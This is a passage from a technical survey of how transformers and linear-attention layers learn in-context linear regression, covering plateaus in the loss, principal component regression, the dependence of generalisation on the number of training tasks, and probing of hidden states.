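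The main advantage of the two-phase procedure is that it applies beyond in-context learning. It also predicts that two-layer linear networks learn the singular vectors of their data one by one, and that networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) learn one frequency at a time. The loss therefore falls in steps in several models where small units must grow before they can contribute.

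Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to gradient flow only for diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. For attention, the procedure is an approximation that fits the simulations. They note that the theory covers only two-layer networks and that loss curves in practice do not always show visible steps. The derivation uses the same layer and data as Zhang and colleagues, so it supports their mathematics but adds no evidence about other attention models.

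The sequence also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses the same regression task with spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of the optimiser Muon. Plain gradient descent takes small steps in directions where the gradient is small. Spectral gradient descent keeps the singular vectors of each gradient matrix but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, so it moves as fast in weak directions as in strong ones.

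In their two-dimensional example, gradient flow learned the heads one after the other, while the spectral version learned both together and avoided the saddle points. If all four heads in the example above grew at the same constant speed, the last would finish about 50% later than the first, because it has to reach 1.95 instead of 1.31. Under gradient flow, the last head waits 16 times as long as the first before it grows, if both start equal. If the heads grew at the same speed and training stopped early, the layer would have learned part of every component, which is not principal component regression. The staged growth therefore comes from gradient descent as well as from the attention layer.

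### Why an early stop gives principal component regression

On plateau $m+1$, the layer uses the first $m$ eigenvectors and computes

$$\hat y_q = \sum_{d=1}^{m} \frac{e_d^\top\beta}{\lambda_d\, g_d}\; e_d^\top x_q .$$

This is the formula for principal component regression from the first section, except that $\lambda_d g_d$ replaces the variance of the context inputs. For very long prompts, $\beta$ approaches $\Lambda w$ and $g_d$ approaches 1, so the prediction approaches

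$$\sum_{d=1}^{m} (e_d^\top w)(e_d^\top x_q) .$$

The layer has then recovered the true coefficients along the first $m$ directions and uses a coefficient of zero along the rest.

For example, suppose the task vector and the query both have a component of 1 along each of the four eigenvectors, so the right answer is 4. With very long prompts, the layer predicts 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at successive levels of the loss. With 31 examples per prompt, its average predictions are 0, 0.90, 1.78, 2.61 and 3.35. The last value is below 4 because of the shrinkage described in the previous section.

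The same computation is also one step of preconditioned gradient descent with a rank-$m$ preconditioner. The name "principal component regression" is useful because it also indicates which directions the layer does not use.

In statistics, the usual reason to drop low-variance components is to keep noise out of the coefficients. The outputs here have no noise, and each missing component makes the predictions worse on average. The layer leaves components out only because their attention heads have not yet grown.

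### Components in the weights and components in the prompt

These are the principal components of the training distribution, whereas textbook principal component regression computes them from the data being fitted. The layer's key and query vectors encode the eigenvectors, and the sizes of its weights encode the variances.

In the two-example prompt from the first section, $\beta$ was $(1,2)$, and regression on the prompt's own top component, the second coordinate, predicted 1 at the query $(1,1)$. Suppose a layer is trained on long prompts whose inputs have variance 2 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and training stops after the first drop. The layer then uses only the first coordinate. Its coefficients are $(0.5, 0)$, so it predicts 0.5 instead of 1. If the training variances were swapped, the layer would also predict 1, and we could not tell from this prompt that the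 component came from the weights.

The same mismatch can substantially increase the average error over many prompts. Suppose the four-dimensional layer stops training after its first drop in loss, then receives long prompts in which the variances along the four eigenvectors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Regression on the top component of each prompt would leave an average squared error of 0.6. The layer would still use the old first eigenvector, which now has the least variance, and would divide by the wrong variance. Its error in the long-prompt limit would be 0.96, only slightly better than always predicting zero.

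The search for principal components happens during training, over a very large number of prompts, and the forward pass only applies the result. Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026) conclude in *Attention-based PCA* that attention performs principal component analysis, but there too the search happens during training. They train a softmax layer with a single weight vector, which serves as both key and query, to reconstruct each input from all the inputs in the prompt, with no outputs to predict. They prove that when all prompts are very long and have the same covariance, gradient flow turns the weight vector towards the top eigenvector of that covariance from almost any start. The other eigenvectors are saddle points. The result holds approximately for shorter prompts, if they are still long enough.

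The trained layer projects each input onto the top eigenvector, but that eigenvector is again a trained weight. Maulen-Soto and Boyer note that for very long prompts, the training equations are a variant of Oja's flow, a classical method that finds the top component by updating a vector over a stream of data. The principal component analysis therefore happens during training. They also let the covariance vary randomly between prompts, around an average in which one direction stands out. The weight vector then turns towards that shared direction, because a single trained vector could not follow the top component of each prompt.

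A network can compute a component from the prompt itself, but it needs a different design. *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (2025) gives weights that make a deep transformer approximate the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix to turn the vector towards the top eigenvector. The network then estimates the eigenvalue, subtracts that component from the matrix and starts on the next one. As with the constructions for regression, this shows only that a transformer can express the method.

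*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) proves that training can find such a solution. The model applies one layer of linear attention several times and rescales every token to length 1 after each pass. The prompt contains the inputs, as the columns of a matrix $X$, and a random starting vector $a$. The training loss is the squared distance between the final vector and the top principal direction of that prompt (or the space of such directions, if several tie). Training does not supply the intermediate results of the power method.

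The training data make it impossible to store the answer. Rotating all the inputs of a prompt leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged, so no direction is more likely than another to be the top component. By the same symmetry, a single regression layer trained on rotated prompts of this kind could do no better than store a multiple of the identity. Wu and colleagues show that gradient descent, from a particular simple starting point, reduces the looped model's weights to two numbers. If $\rho$ is their product, each pass computes

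$$a \leftarrow \frac{(I + \rho\, XX^\top)\,a}{\lVert (I + \rho\, XX^\top)\,a \rVert} .$$

As training continues, $\rho$ grows without limit, the identity matrix becomes negligible, and each pass becomes one step of the power method. Suppose $XX^\top$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and $a$ starts with equal entries. In the limit of large $\rho$, the first entry of $a$ is 1/4 of the second after one pass, 1/16 after two and 1/64 after three. If $\rho$ were 1, the fractions would be 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064.

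The rescaling allows $\rho$ to grow. Without it, a larger $\rho$ also makes the output longer, and training settles on a finite value. Wu and colleagues prove this for a single layer trained to reproduce one step of the power method. When they run that layer repeatedly, it still approaches the top component, but more slowly than the power method.

Because the finished model stores no directions, it also works on data unlike its training data. The guarantee covers any set of inputs of length 1, as long as the starting vector is not at right angles to the top component. In experiments with 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, the weights matched the predicted form. After 2,000 rounds of training, all the entries were small except those on the two diagonals that hold the two numbers.

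The model clearly computes a component from the prompt, but it was trained to output that component and does not use it in a regression. The power-method theorem does not establish whether a network would compute components from the prompt if the loss depended only on predicting $y_q$.

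## How architecture, initialisation and training tasks change what is learned

A layer of linear attention learns principal components one at a time only under certain conditions. The previous section assumed separate key and query matrices of rank one, very small initial weights and a new task vector for every prompt. Changing the matrices or the initial weights can alter the algorithm the layer runs partway through training, and reusing task vectors across prompts can also alter the final algorithm.

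### Merged keys and queries

Many theoretical papers, including the convergence proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, merge each head's key and query matrices into one. Training then adjusts the $D \times D$ block $U_i$ directly, instead of two vectors whose product is $U_i$. Both versions reach the same minimum, but Zhang and colleagues show that the merged layer's loss has only one plateau, at the start, followed by a single sudden drop.

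To explain this, they first rewrite the attention layer as a simpler network. Let $z$ be the list of all $D^2$ products of an entry of $\beta$ with an entry of $x_q$, and let $u_i$ list the entries of $U_i$ in the same order. The prediction is then $\sum_i v_i\,(u_i^\top z)$, which is a two-layer linear network with input $z$, first-layer weights $u_i$ and second-layer weights $v_i$. The entries of $z$ are cubic in the numbers in the prompt. When they trained the attention layer and this network on the same data from the same initial weights, the two loss curves matched.

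To see where training can stall, let $M = \sum_i v_i U_i$ as before, and let $G = \Lambda^2 - \mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2]M\Lambda$ be the direction in which a change to $M$ lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow changes the weights as follows, where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries:

$$\text{merged:}\qquad \dot U_i = v_i\, G, \qquad \dot v_i = \langle U_i, G\rangle$$

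$$\text{separate:}\qquad \dot k_i = v_i\, G q_i, \qquad \dot q_i = v_i\, G^\top k_i, \qquad \dot v_i = k_i^\top G q_i$$

In the merged layer, a head with a nonzero $v_i$ keeps changing until $G$ is zero, which happens only at the minimum. If every $v_i$ is zero, the layer predicts zero. Training can therefore stop at only two functions, the zero prediction and the function computed by the best layer.

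With separate keys and queries, $G$ can be nonzero while the gradient is zero for every active head. After the first drop in the loss, for example, the active head's vectors lie along the first eigenvector of $\Lambda$, while $G$ has components only along the other eigenvectors. Both $Gq_i$ and $G^\top k_i$ are then zero, so the loss stays level until another head grows.

A merged head learns all the directions together. Near the start, $G$ is close to $\Lambda^2$, so every $U_i$ grows towards a multiple of $\Lambda^2$. With input variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the strengths along the four eigenvectors stay in the ratio 16 : 9 : 4 : 1 throughout the plateau. They end at 2.25, 2.92, 4.19 and 7.38, which are the multipliers of the best layer. High-variance directions still reach their final strengths first, but the others are already growing by then, without a new head.

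The plateau is also much shorter for the same initial size. If $w_0$ is the overall size of the initial weights in each layer of the equivalent network, the wait is about

$$\frac{1}{\lVert \Lambda^2\rVert}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_0},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the four-dimensional example, starting at 0.01 gives a wait of about 24 units of time, compared with 625 for the first drop with separate matrices. A start ten times smaller adds only 12 units to the merged wait but makes the other ten times as long. The reason is that a product of two small weights grows at a rate proportional to its size, while a product of three grows more slowly at first and then faster.

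For inputs with unit variance in every direction, Zhang and colleagues solve the whole course of training from very small weights. The layer predicts $\hat y_q = \sigma(t)\,\beta^\top x_q$, with

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t}}{\left(1 + \frac{D+1}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t} - 1\right) + \sqrt{D}/w_0^2}.$$

With four dimensions, 31 examples and $w_0 = 0.01$, $\sigma$ is 0.003 after one unit of time. It reaches 10% of its final value of 0.86 at 1.9 units and 90% at 3.0. Throughout training, the layer performs a single gradient step, whose size grows. Stopping early therefore makes the step too small, but never produces principal component regression.

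The merged heads are also redundant. When training starts from small weights, the matrices $U_i$ stay nearly parallel and differ only in scale, so eight heads compute the same function as one. With separate rank-one matrices, the layer instead needs a head for each component.

A third version of the layer trains without a plateau. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* fixes the value matrix at the identity and trains only the merged key-query matrix. The prediction is then linear in the trained weights, so the loss is quadratic and has no saddle points. Along each eigenvector of the loss's curvature matrix, the weights approach their final value exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. Layers that express nearly the same family of functions can therefore train with zero, one or $D$ plateaus, depending on how their weights multiply together.

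### Rank, initial size and softmax

Practical transformers lie between these extremes. Their key and query matrices have some rank $R$, usually chosen so that $R$ times the number of heads equals $D$. A head then contains $R$ pairs of key and query vectors, all of which share one value weight:

$$\hat y_q = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i \sum_{r=1}^{R} (\beta^\top k_{i,r})(q_{i,r}^\top x_q)$$

The shared weight speeds up the learning of every pair after the first. In the four-dimensional example, $v_i$ is 1.31 after the first drop. A second pair in the same head can then grow from 0.01 to 1 along the second eigenvector in roughly 40 units of time, because the large $v_i$ multiplies its gradient. A new head starting at 0.01 would need about 1,111 units, because its value weight would also have to grow from near zero.

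Long plateaus therefore occur only when the number of learned components is a multiple of $R$, just before a new head has to grow. (Zhang and colleagues write that the number "divides" $R$, but their loss curves show multiples.) They tested this in eight dimensions with 31 examples per prompt. The input variances were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and summed to 1. The table shows where the long plateaus occur and the losses implied by the formula from the previous section.

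| Rank of keys and queries | Components in use at the long plateaus | Loss at those plateaus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0.67, 0.52, 0.42, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.24 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0.52, 0.36, 0.27 |
| 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 0.36 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

At the other levels the loss pauses briefly or not at all. The same $2^D$ fixed points exist at every rank, so regression on three components is still a possible stage for a rank-four layer, but a checkpoint is unlikely to fall within that stage. In runs with 32 and 64 dimensions, the loss curves were noisier but had the same general shape.

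The initial weights matter as much as the rank. When the researchers made them larger, all the plateaus in the loss became shorter. At the largest sizes the plateaus disappeared and the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve, with either merged or separate matrices. This is typical of lazy learning, in which the weights start large enough to fit the data without moving far. The account of growing components applies to the opposite case, in which heads turn towards an eigenvector while their weights are still tiny. Initial weights used in practice often fall between these two cases, and at intermediate sizes the loss curves looked like a mixture of both.

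Zhang and colleagues repeated the main experiments with softmax attention. The loss dropped once when a softmax layer had merged keys and queries, but several times, with much slower training between drops, when the layer had separate rank-one matrices. The number of drops therefore seems to depend on the parametrisation in softmax attention too.

However, these softmax experiments report only loss curves, which don't establish that the layers performed principal component regression. The derivation of the components doesn't apply to them because a softmax prediction doesn't have the form $\beta^\top M x_q$. Plateaus alone are weak evidence, as the runs with equal variances showed. Identifying the algorithm would require comparing the softmax layer's predictions with those of principal component regression at each plateau, or its key vectors with the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$.

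### A task vector that keeps coming back

So far, every prompt has had a new task vector. If the same vector appears often in training, the layer can also store it in its weights. Theorists call this in-weight learning.

Zhang and colleagues used one fixed task vector, $w_0$, in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training prompts and drew new vectors for the rest. They tested a merged layer separately on $w_0$ and on new task vectors. The training loss and the error on $w_0$ just after the first drop were lower when a larger share of the training prompts used $w_0$.

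Storing the vector requires some of the weights that earlier sections set to zero. Those weights stay at zero only because positive and negative task vectors cancel on average, and a fixed vector upsets this balance. One of the extra terms in the prediction is then

$$a_i^\top \hat\Lambda\, U_i\, x_q ,$$

where $a_i$ is a vector in the value matrix. If $a_i$ equals $w_0$ and $U_i$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, this term is approximately $w_0^\top x_q$. That is the right answer for the fixed task, and the layer obtains it without using any of the outputs in the prompt.

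### From memorised tasks to ridge regression

A full transformer can store many task vectors and look for the one that fits a prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many different training tasks a model needs before it stops relying on stored vectors and can solve new tasks. They drew $T$ task vectors once from a standard normal distribution and used one at random for each training prompt, with new inputs and noise every time.

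The main model was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer. Prompts had up to 16 examples in eight dimensions, with a noise variance of 0.25. The standard run used 500,000 training steps with 256 prompts each, or 128 million prompts in total.

Two predictors serve as references. The best one for the training tasks is an average of the stored task vectors, weighted by how well each fits the context:

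$$\hat w = \sum_{j=1}^{T} p_j\, w_j, \qquad p_j \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{n}(y_n - w_j^\top x_n)^2\Big)$$

Raventós and colleagues use the name dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error", for the best predictor when tasks come from the finite set of weight vectors used in training. The best predictor for new tasks from the full normal distribution is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance, which does not use the training vectors.

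dMMSE and ridge regression can differ greatly on a short prompt. In the two-example prompt from the first section, the right answer at the query $(1,1)$ is 3. Suppose the training set contained only the task vectors $(1,1)$ and $(3,0)$. Their total squared errors on the context are 1 and 5, so with a noise variance of 0.25, dMMSE puts more than 99.9% of its weight on $(1,1)$ and predicts 2. Ridge regression predicts 2.54, which is closer to 3.

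With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error was close to that of dMMSE, and it did well on the training tasks but badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its error moved towards that of ridge regression on both the training tasks and new ones. This change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by doubling and quadrupling the number of training prompts without adding any tasks.

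With up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, training on more prompts per task favoured memorisation, but from $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks upwards it brought the model closer to ridge regression. The threshold was the same whether the number of training steps or the batch size was doubled. The researchers infer that the change from memorisation to ridge regression would become perfectly sharp with unlimited prompts per task.

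The effect of additional training thus changes at the threshold, but performance on new tasks begins to improve well before it. To test models directly on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers moved gradually between pairs of training vectors, keeping the length about the same. Halfway between them, a model trained on 32 tasks did as badly as dMMSE. A model trained on 1,024 tasks did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

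These results are surprising because dMMSE has the lowest possible training error for any finite set of tasks. A model that behaves like ridge regression has therefore failed to minimise its training loss, and this failure is what allows it to solve new tasks. The researchers considered three less interesting explanations:

- With enough stored tasks, dMMSE itself approaches ridge regression. But at the threshold, dMMSE was still clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks.
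- The model might remember the tasks only roughly. The researchers replaced each stored vector in dMMSE with a normal distribution around it and tuned the width for new tasks. The transformer still did better.
- The model might simply need more training. A four-layer model had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and it stayed there when they trained for four times as many steps.

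Below the threshold, the four-layer model first approached ridge regression during training and later moved away. For up to 1,024 tasks, quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the time the model took to get closest. Above the threshold, the model kept getting closer to ridge regression until training ended, though a return to memorisation after much longer training remains possible.

The threshold depends on the model and the task. When the researchers kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant and lengthened the prompts in proportion to the dimension, the threshold was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions, $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Adding layers or width to the small model raised the threshold, possibly because larger models can memorise more tasks. Widening the eight-layer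 model did not change it.

All these comparisons concern outputs, so they show only that the transformer matches ridge regression.

### How many tasks a linear layer needs

A single linear-attention layer needs far fewer tasks, partly because it cannot store them individually. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, bound the number for a layer whose matrix $M$ is trained directly by stochastic gradient descent. Every prompt has its own task vector, so the number of tasks $T$ is also the number of prompts. Apart from constants, and for task vectors with unit variance, the layer's expected error exceeds the minimum by at most a term that shrinks with training plus

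$$\big(\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) + \sigma^2\big)\,\frac{D_{\text{eff}}\,\log T}{T}.$$

The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ roughly counts the entries of $M$ that the training run is long enough to learn. It is at most $D^2$, which it reaches when all input directions have the same variance and $T$ is large. It can be much smaller if the variances fall quickly. When each direction has half the variance of the one before, the bound depends on the prompt length but not on $D$, so learning even a very large matrix takes only a limited number of tasks.

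Enough tasks bring the layer close to its best weights, but the best layer still isn't ridge regression. It stores

$$M = \left(\frac{N+1}{N}\,\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) + \sigma^2}{N}\, I\right)^{-1},$$

so output noise simply adds to the shrinkage found earlier for noiseless prompts. Wu and colleagues prove that when the noise is at least comparable to the signal, this layer's excess error is within a constant factor of that of ridge regression, provided that test prompts are about as long as training prompts. On shorter prompts it can fall behind. If the input variances are proportional to $1, 1/4, 1/9$ and so on, and the test prompts are a hundred times shorter than the training prompts, the excess error is about ten times that of ridge regression.

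Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, separate the number of tasks from the number of prompts, so each of $T$ task vectors can appear in many of the $P$ training prompts. They let the dimension $D$ grow while keeping $T/D$, $N/D$ and $P/D^2$ fixed, where $N$ is the number of examples in a prompt. They use these ratios because a prompt needs about $D$ examples to determine a task vector, training needs about $D$ tasks to estimate their covariance, and the layer has about $D^2$ weights to fit. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations in 100 dimensions agree with the formulas.

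More prompts do not always help. Suppose that there are very many tasks, the contexts are long, the noise variance is 0.01 and training has no penalty on large weights. The formulas then give these errors on new tasks:

| Training prompts, as a multiple of $D^2$ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

The error peaks when the number of prompts equals the number of weights, because the layer then has just enough weights to fit every training prompt, including the noise. Penalising large weights suppresses the peak.

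*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* describes the same region through the curvature of the loss. With half as many prompts as weights, half of the eigenvalues are zero, so training does not change the weights along those directions unless weight decay shrinks them. With as many prompts as weights, many eigenvalues are close to zero, so the weights change very slowly along those directions and may end far from the values that suit new prompts. The stopping time therefore affects the result even when there is no plateau.

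### Fewer tasks than dimensions

To find out when the layer generalises, Lu and colleagues subtract its error on the training tasks from its error on new tasks. When contexts are very long, the number of prompts relative to $D^2$ grows even faster than the contexts, and there is little noise, this gap approaches $1 - T/D$ if the number of training tasks $T$ is smaller than the input dimension $D$, and is zero if $T$ is larger. The layer therefore begins to generalise when $T$ passes $D$.

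If there are $T < D$ training task vectors, they all lie in a subspace of fewer than $D$ dimensions, and the layer learns to use only that subspace. On average, a new task vector has a share $1 - T/D$ of its squared length outside this subspace, and the layer gets that part wrong.

The same thing happens with an unlimited number of tasks if they all lie in a smaller subspace. Researchers call such tasks low-rank. For unit-variance inputs and noiseless outputs, let $\Omega$ be the covariance of the task vectors. Minimising the expected error gives

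$$M = \left(\Omega + \frac{\Omega + \mathrm{tr}(\Omega)\, I}{N}\right)^{-1}\Omega .$$

If the task vectors have unit variance within an $r$-dimensional subspace and none outside it, $M$ scales directions inside the subspace by $N/(N+r+1)$ and sets those outside to zero. The layer is then the best one for an $r$-dimensional problem. This resembles principal component regression, except that the components come from the tasks, because the inputs vary equally in all directions.

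A layer trained on prompts of 31 examples in four dimensions, with all task vectors in a fixed plane, has an error of 9% of the variance of $y$ on such tasks, compared with 14% for a layer trained on task vectors in all four dimensions. The first layer's error rises to 57% on new tasks that use all four dimensions. If it had separate rank-one keys and queries, its loss would also drop at most twice during training instead of four times.

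The number of tasks is an incomplete measure of diversity, because a million task vectors in one plane give no information about the other directions. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* tests another measure of diversity in transformers trained on linear functions. As diversity increases, the models move from a specialised solution, which works only within the training distribution of tasks, to one that also works outside it.

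The theory for linear attention predicts, as Raventós and colleagues reported, that the required number of tasks grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. But in eight dimensions, it puts the linear layer's transition at about eight tasks, whereas the eight-layer transformer's threshold was above 16,000. One reason for the gap is that the two groups measured different things. Another is that the squared error of a layer predicting $\beta^\top M x_q$ depends on the task vectors only through their covariance, so the layer cannot learn, as a deep transformer can, that a prompt must come from one of 500 particular tasks.

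### Ridge regression first, memorised tasks later

A transformer trained on an intermediate number of tasks can learn ridge regression and then lose it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed up an earlier observation of this by Panwar and colleagues. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on between 1 and $2^{15}$ tasks, and one on unlimited tasks. Prompts again had 16 examples in eight dimensions, with a noise variance of 0.125. Each set of tasks contained all the smaller sets, so every model trained on the same first task and the researchers could compare the models' predictions on it.

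| Training tasks | Error on new tasks during training | Predictor that the final model resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Falls towards that of ridge regression, then rises | dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then rises part of the way | Between the two |
| 362 or more | Falls and stays low | Ridge regression |

With six or eight tasks, the error dipped only partly before rising, and with fewer still the models went straight to dMMSE.

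To follow this change without choosing reference algorithms in advance, the researchers collected every model's predictions on 512 fixed prompts at many points in training and applied principal component analysis to them. This analysis describes how the models differ from one another, not whether a model itself uses principal components. The second component corresponded to the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression. Up to the threshold, models trained on more tasks moved further towards ridge regression before turning to dMMSE. The first two components captured only 27.5% of the variation, so they miss much of the models' behaviour.

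Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. They borrow it from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution after $n$ samples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n .$$

Here $\ell$ is the solution's loss and $\lambda$ its local learning coefficient, which acts as an effective number of parameters. The coefficient is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the simpler solution can be favoured at first and the more accurate one later.

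Suppose, with invented numbers, that dMMSE has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but a coefficient 20 higher. The preference then switches from ridge regression to dMMSE after about 20,000 samples. With more training tasks, ridge regression becomes nearly optimal for the training set, so the two losses get closer. If the losses differed by only 0.001, the switch would come after about 250,000 samples.

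The measurements partly support this account. The loss advantage of dMMSE shrank as the number of tasks grew. The estimated coefficient of models that ended near dMMSE rose with the number of tasks, and passed that of the ridge-like models around the number of tasks at which the detour first appeared. But the coefficient stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that the trained models may only partly approximate dMMSE.

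The formula has a larger problem above the threshold. It implies that ridge regression should always give way to dMMSE eventually, yet models trained on 362 or more tasks never made the switch. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, insufficient training and a gradual loss of the ability to change as possible reasons. Gradient-based training may also differ from the Bayesian inference that the formula is based on. Their analysis doesn't settle the question, so the trade-off plausibly explains the detour but doesn't yet explain the threshold.

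### Naming the algorithm a model learned

A claim about which algorithm a transformer learned needs to specify the checkpoint, the parametrisation and the distribution of training tasks, including how many tasks there are and which directions they cover. The same 64-task transformer could appear to use ridge regression when its error on new tasks is lowest, and memorised tasks at the end of training. Similarly, a partly trained linear attention layer may be performing principal component regression or a small gradient step, depending on whether its keys and queries are separate.

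Easy test prompts can also hide these differences, because dMMSE and ridge regression give nearly the same predictions on a long prompt from one of the training tasks.

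## Full transformers: predictions, depth and hidden states

Researchers cannot easily check a full transformer's millions of weights against a hand-built construction, so they first compare its predictions with those of known algorithms. They then examine how the match changes with depth and search the hidden states for quantities those algorithms would compute.

### Close to least squares

Garg and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, eight heads per layer and 9.5 million weights. Inputs and task vectors had 20 dimensions, each with unit variance, and the outputs had no noise. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with 64 new prompts per step. The researchers divided squared errors by 20, so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

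Least squares has zero error once a prompt contains 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. With fewer than 20 examples, the shortest coefficient vector that fits them is the projection of $w$ onto the space spanned by the context inputs. Garg and colleagues took the gradient of the network's prediction with respect to the query, and it pointed almost exactly along this projection.

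The network does not simply store task vectors during training and retrieve the closest one. It saw 32 million task vectors in training, but even the best of these for a given prompt would leave an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 different task vectors had an error close to the original network's, while the best stored vector would give about 0.5. Any task vector can be written as a combination of 20 stored vectors, but finding the right combination is itself a regression problem. These results do not show which regression algorithm the network uses.

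Garg and colleagues then changed how the query related to the context:

- When the query repeated one of the context inputs, the error was 0.001 after 10 examples. On an ordinary query, no method could get below 0.5 with so few.
- When the query was at right angles to all the context inputs, the examples carried no information about the answer. The network predicted roughly zero, as least squares does.
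- When all the context inputs had the same pattern of signs and the query usually had another, the error was 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40. A method that averages the outputs of the nearest examples did far worse.

The network also differs from least squares on prompts with a fixed sign pattern. Least squares would still have no error, but the network's errors were about three and seven times as large as on ordinary prompts. Inputs with a fixed sign pattern have an average squared size of 13.1 along one direction and 0.36 along each of the others, a ratio of 36. This imbalance doesn't affect exact least squares but slows down iterative methods, so one possible explanation is that the network uses an approximate iterative solver.

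Whether transformers learn least squares also depends on the training data. When every training prompt had only three nonzero coefficients out of 20, the trained network had an error of 0.09 after 10 examples, compared with 0.08 for Lasso, which favours such solutions, and 0.5 for least squares.

### How the match changes with noise and depth

Akyürek and colleagues made the comparison more precise with the two measures from the first section, which compare outputs and implied coefficients. They used eight-dimensional problems and prompts of 40 examples, and tested transformers against least squares, ridge regression, one gradient step on the whole context, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, and averages over nearest neighbours.

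On noiseless prompts, the best network differed from least squares by less than 0.01 on both measures for almost any number of examples. The other reference methods were clearly further away. With noisy outputs, ridge regression was the closest match, and the best-matching penalty rose with the noise. That penalty equaled the optimal one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, for every tested combination of noise variance $\sigma^2$ and task variance $\tau^2$. The noiseless result fits the same pattern, with a penalty of zero.

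The match also depended on the size of the network. The researchers trained networks of different depths on noiseless prompts and compared them where the examples did not fully determine the answer:

| Layers | Closest reference |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though not a close match |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

The poor match with one layer may come from the prompt format, since constructions that take $x$ and $y$ as separate tokens need an extra layer to pair them.

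Akyürek and colleagues describe these results as transitions between algorithms, but a single iterative algorithm that runs for longer in deeper networks could produce the same sequence. Stopping such an algorithm early shrinks the coefficients most along the context's low-variance directions, as ridge regression does. In the two-example prompt, two gradient steps of size 0.5 multiply the least-squares coefficients by 0.44 in the low-variance direction and 1 in the high-variance direction, while ridge regression with penalty 1 multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.8. Finding that ridge regression is the closest match among a few candidates therefore doesn't establish that a four-layer network penalises large coefficients.

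The width of the trained networks gives some evidence about how they work. Akyürek and colleagues' construction for ridge regression stores an inverse matrix in one token, so its width grows with the square of the problem's dimension. The trained networks came close to ridge regression with hidden states of only 16 numbers for eight-dimensional problems and 32 for sixteen-dimensional ones. They must therefore avoid an explicit inverse or spread it over several tokens.

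### What the probes recovered

Akyürek and colleagues next trained probes to predict two vectors from the hidden states of a network that solved four-dimensional problems. The first was the moment vector $\sum_n y_n x_n$, which is the context correlation $\beta$ without the division by $N$. (The paper's abstract uses the term "moment matrices", but the target was this vector.) The second was the vector of least squares coefficients.

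Each probe averaged the hidden states at one layer across positions in the prompt, using trained weights, and passed the result through a linear map or a small two-layer network. The researchers froze the transformer and trained a separate probe for each target and each number of examples.

Both targets were hard to recover from the input layer and much easier deeper in the network. The moment vector became predictable around layer 7 and the coefficients around layer 12. The algorithm would need them in this order because the coefficients depend on the moment vector. The probes put most of their weight on the token for the latest output, the first position with complete information about the latest example. After four examples, which determine the coefficients exactly, the probes spread their weight over the later outputs.

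For comparison, the researchers trained another transformer on prompts that all had the same task vector, so it did not need to learn from the context. Probes recovered the moment vector much less accurately from this network. This suggests that the first network's hidden states contain the moment vector because of the regression task, not merely because a flexible probe can construct it from any representation of the inputs.

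The result is limited evidence about the algorithm. Gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all use the moment vector, so finding it doesn't distinguish between them. The two-layer probes did better than the linear ones, so the network doesn't store these vectors in the simple form that the constructions use. A nonlinear probe may also do some of the calculation itself. For example, if a hidden state contained the moment vector and the covariance of the context, the probe could learn to combine them into approximate coefficients that the transformer never computes.

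### Information that is present but unused

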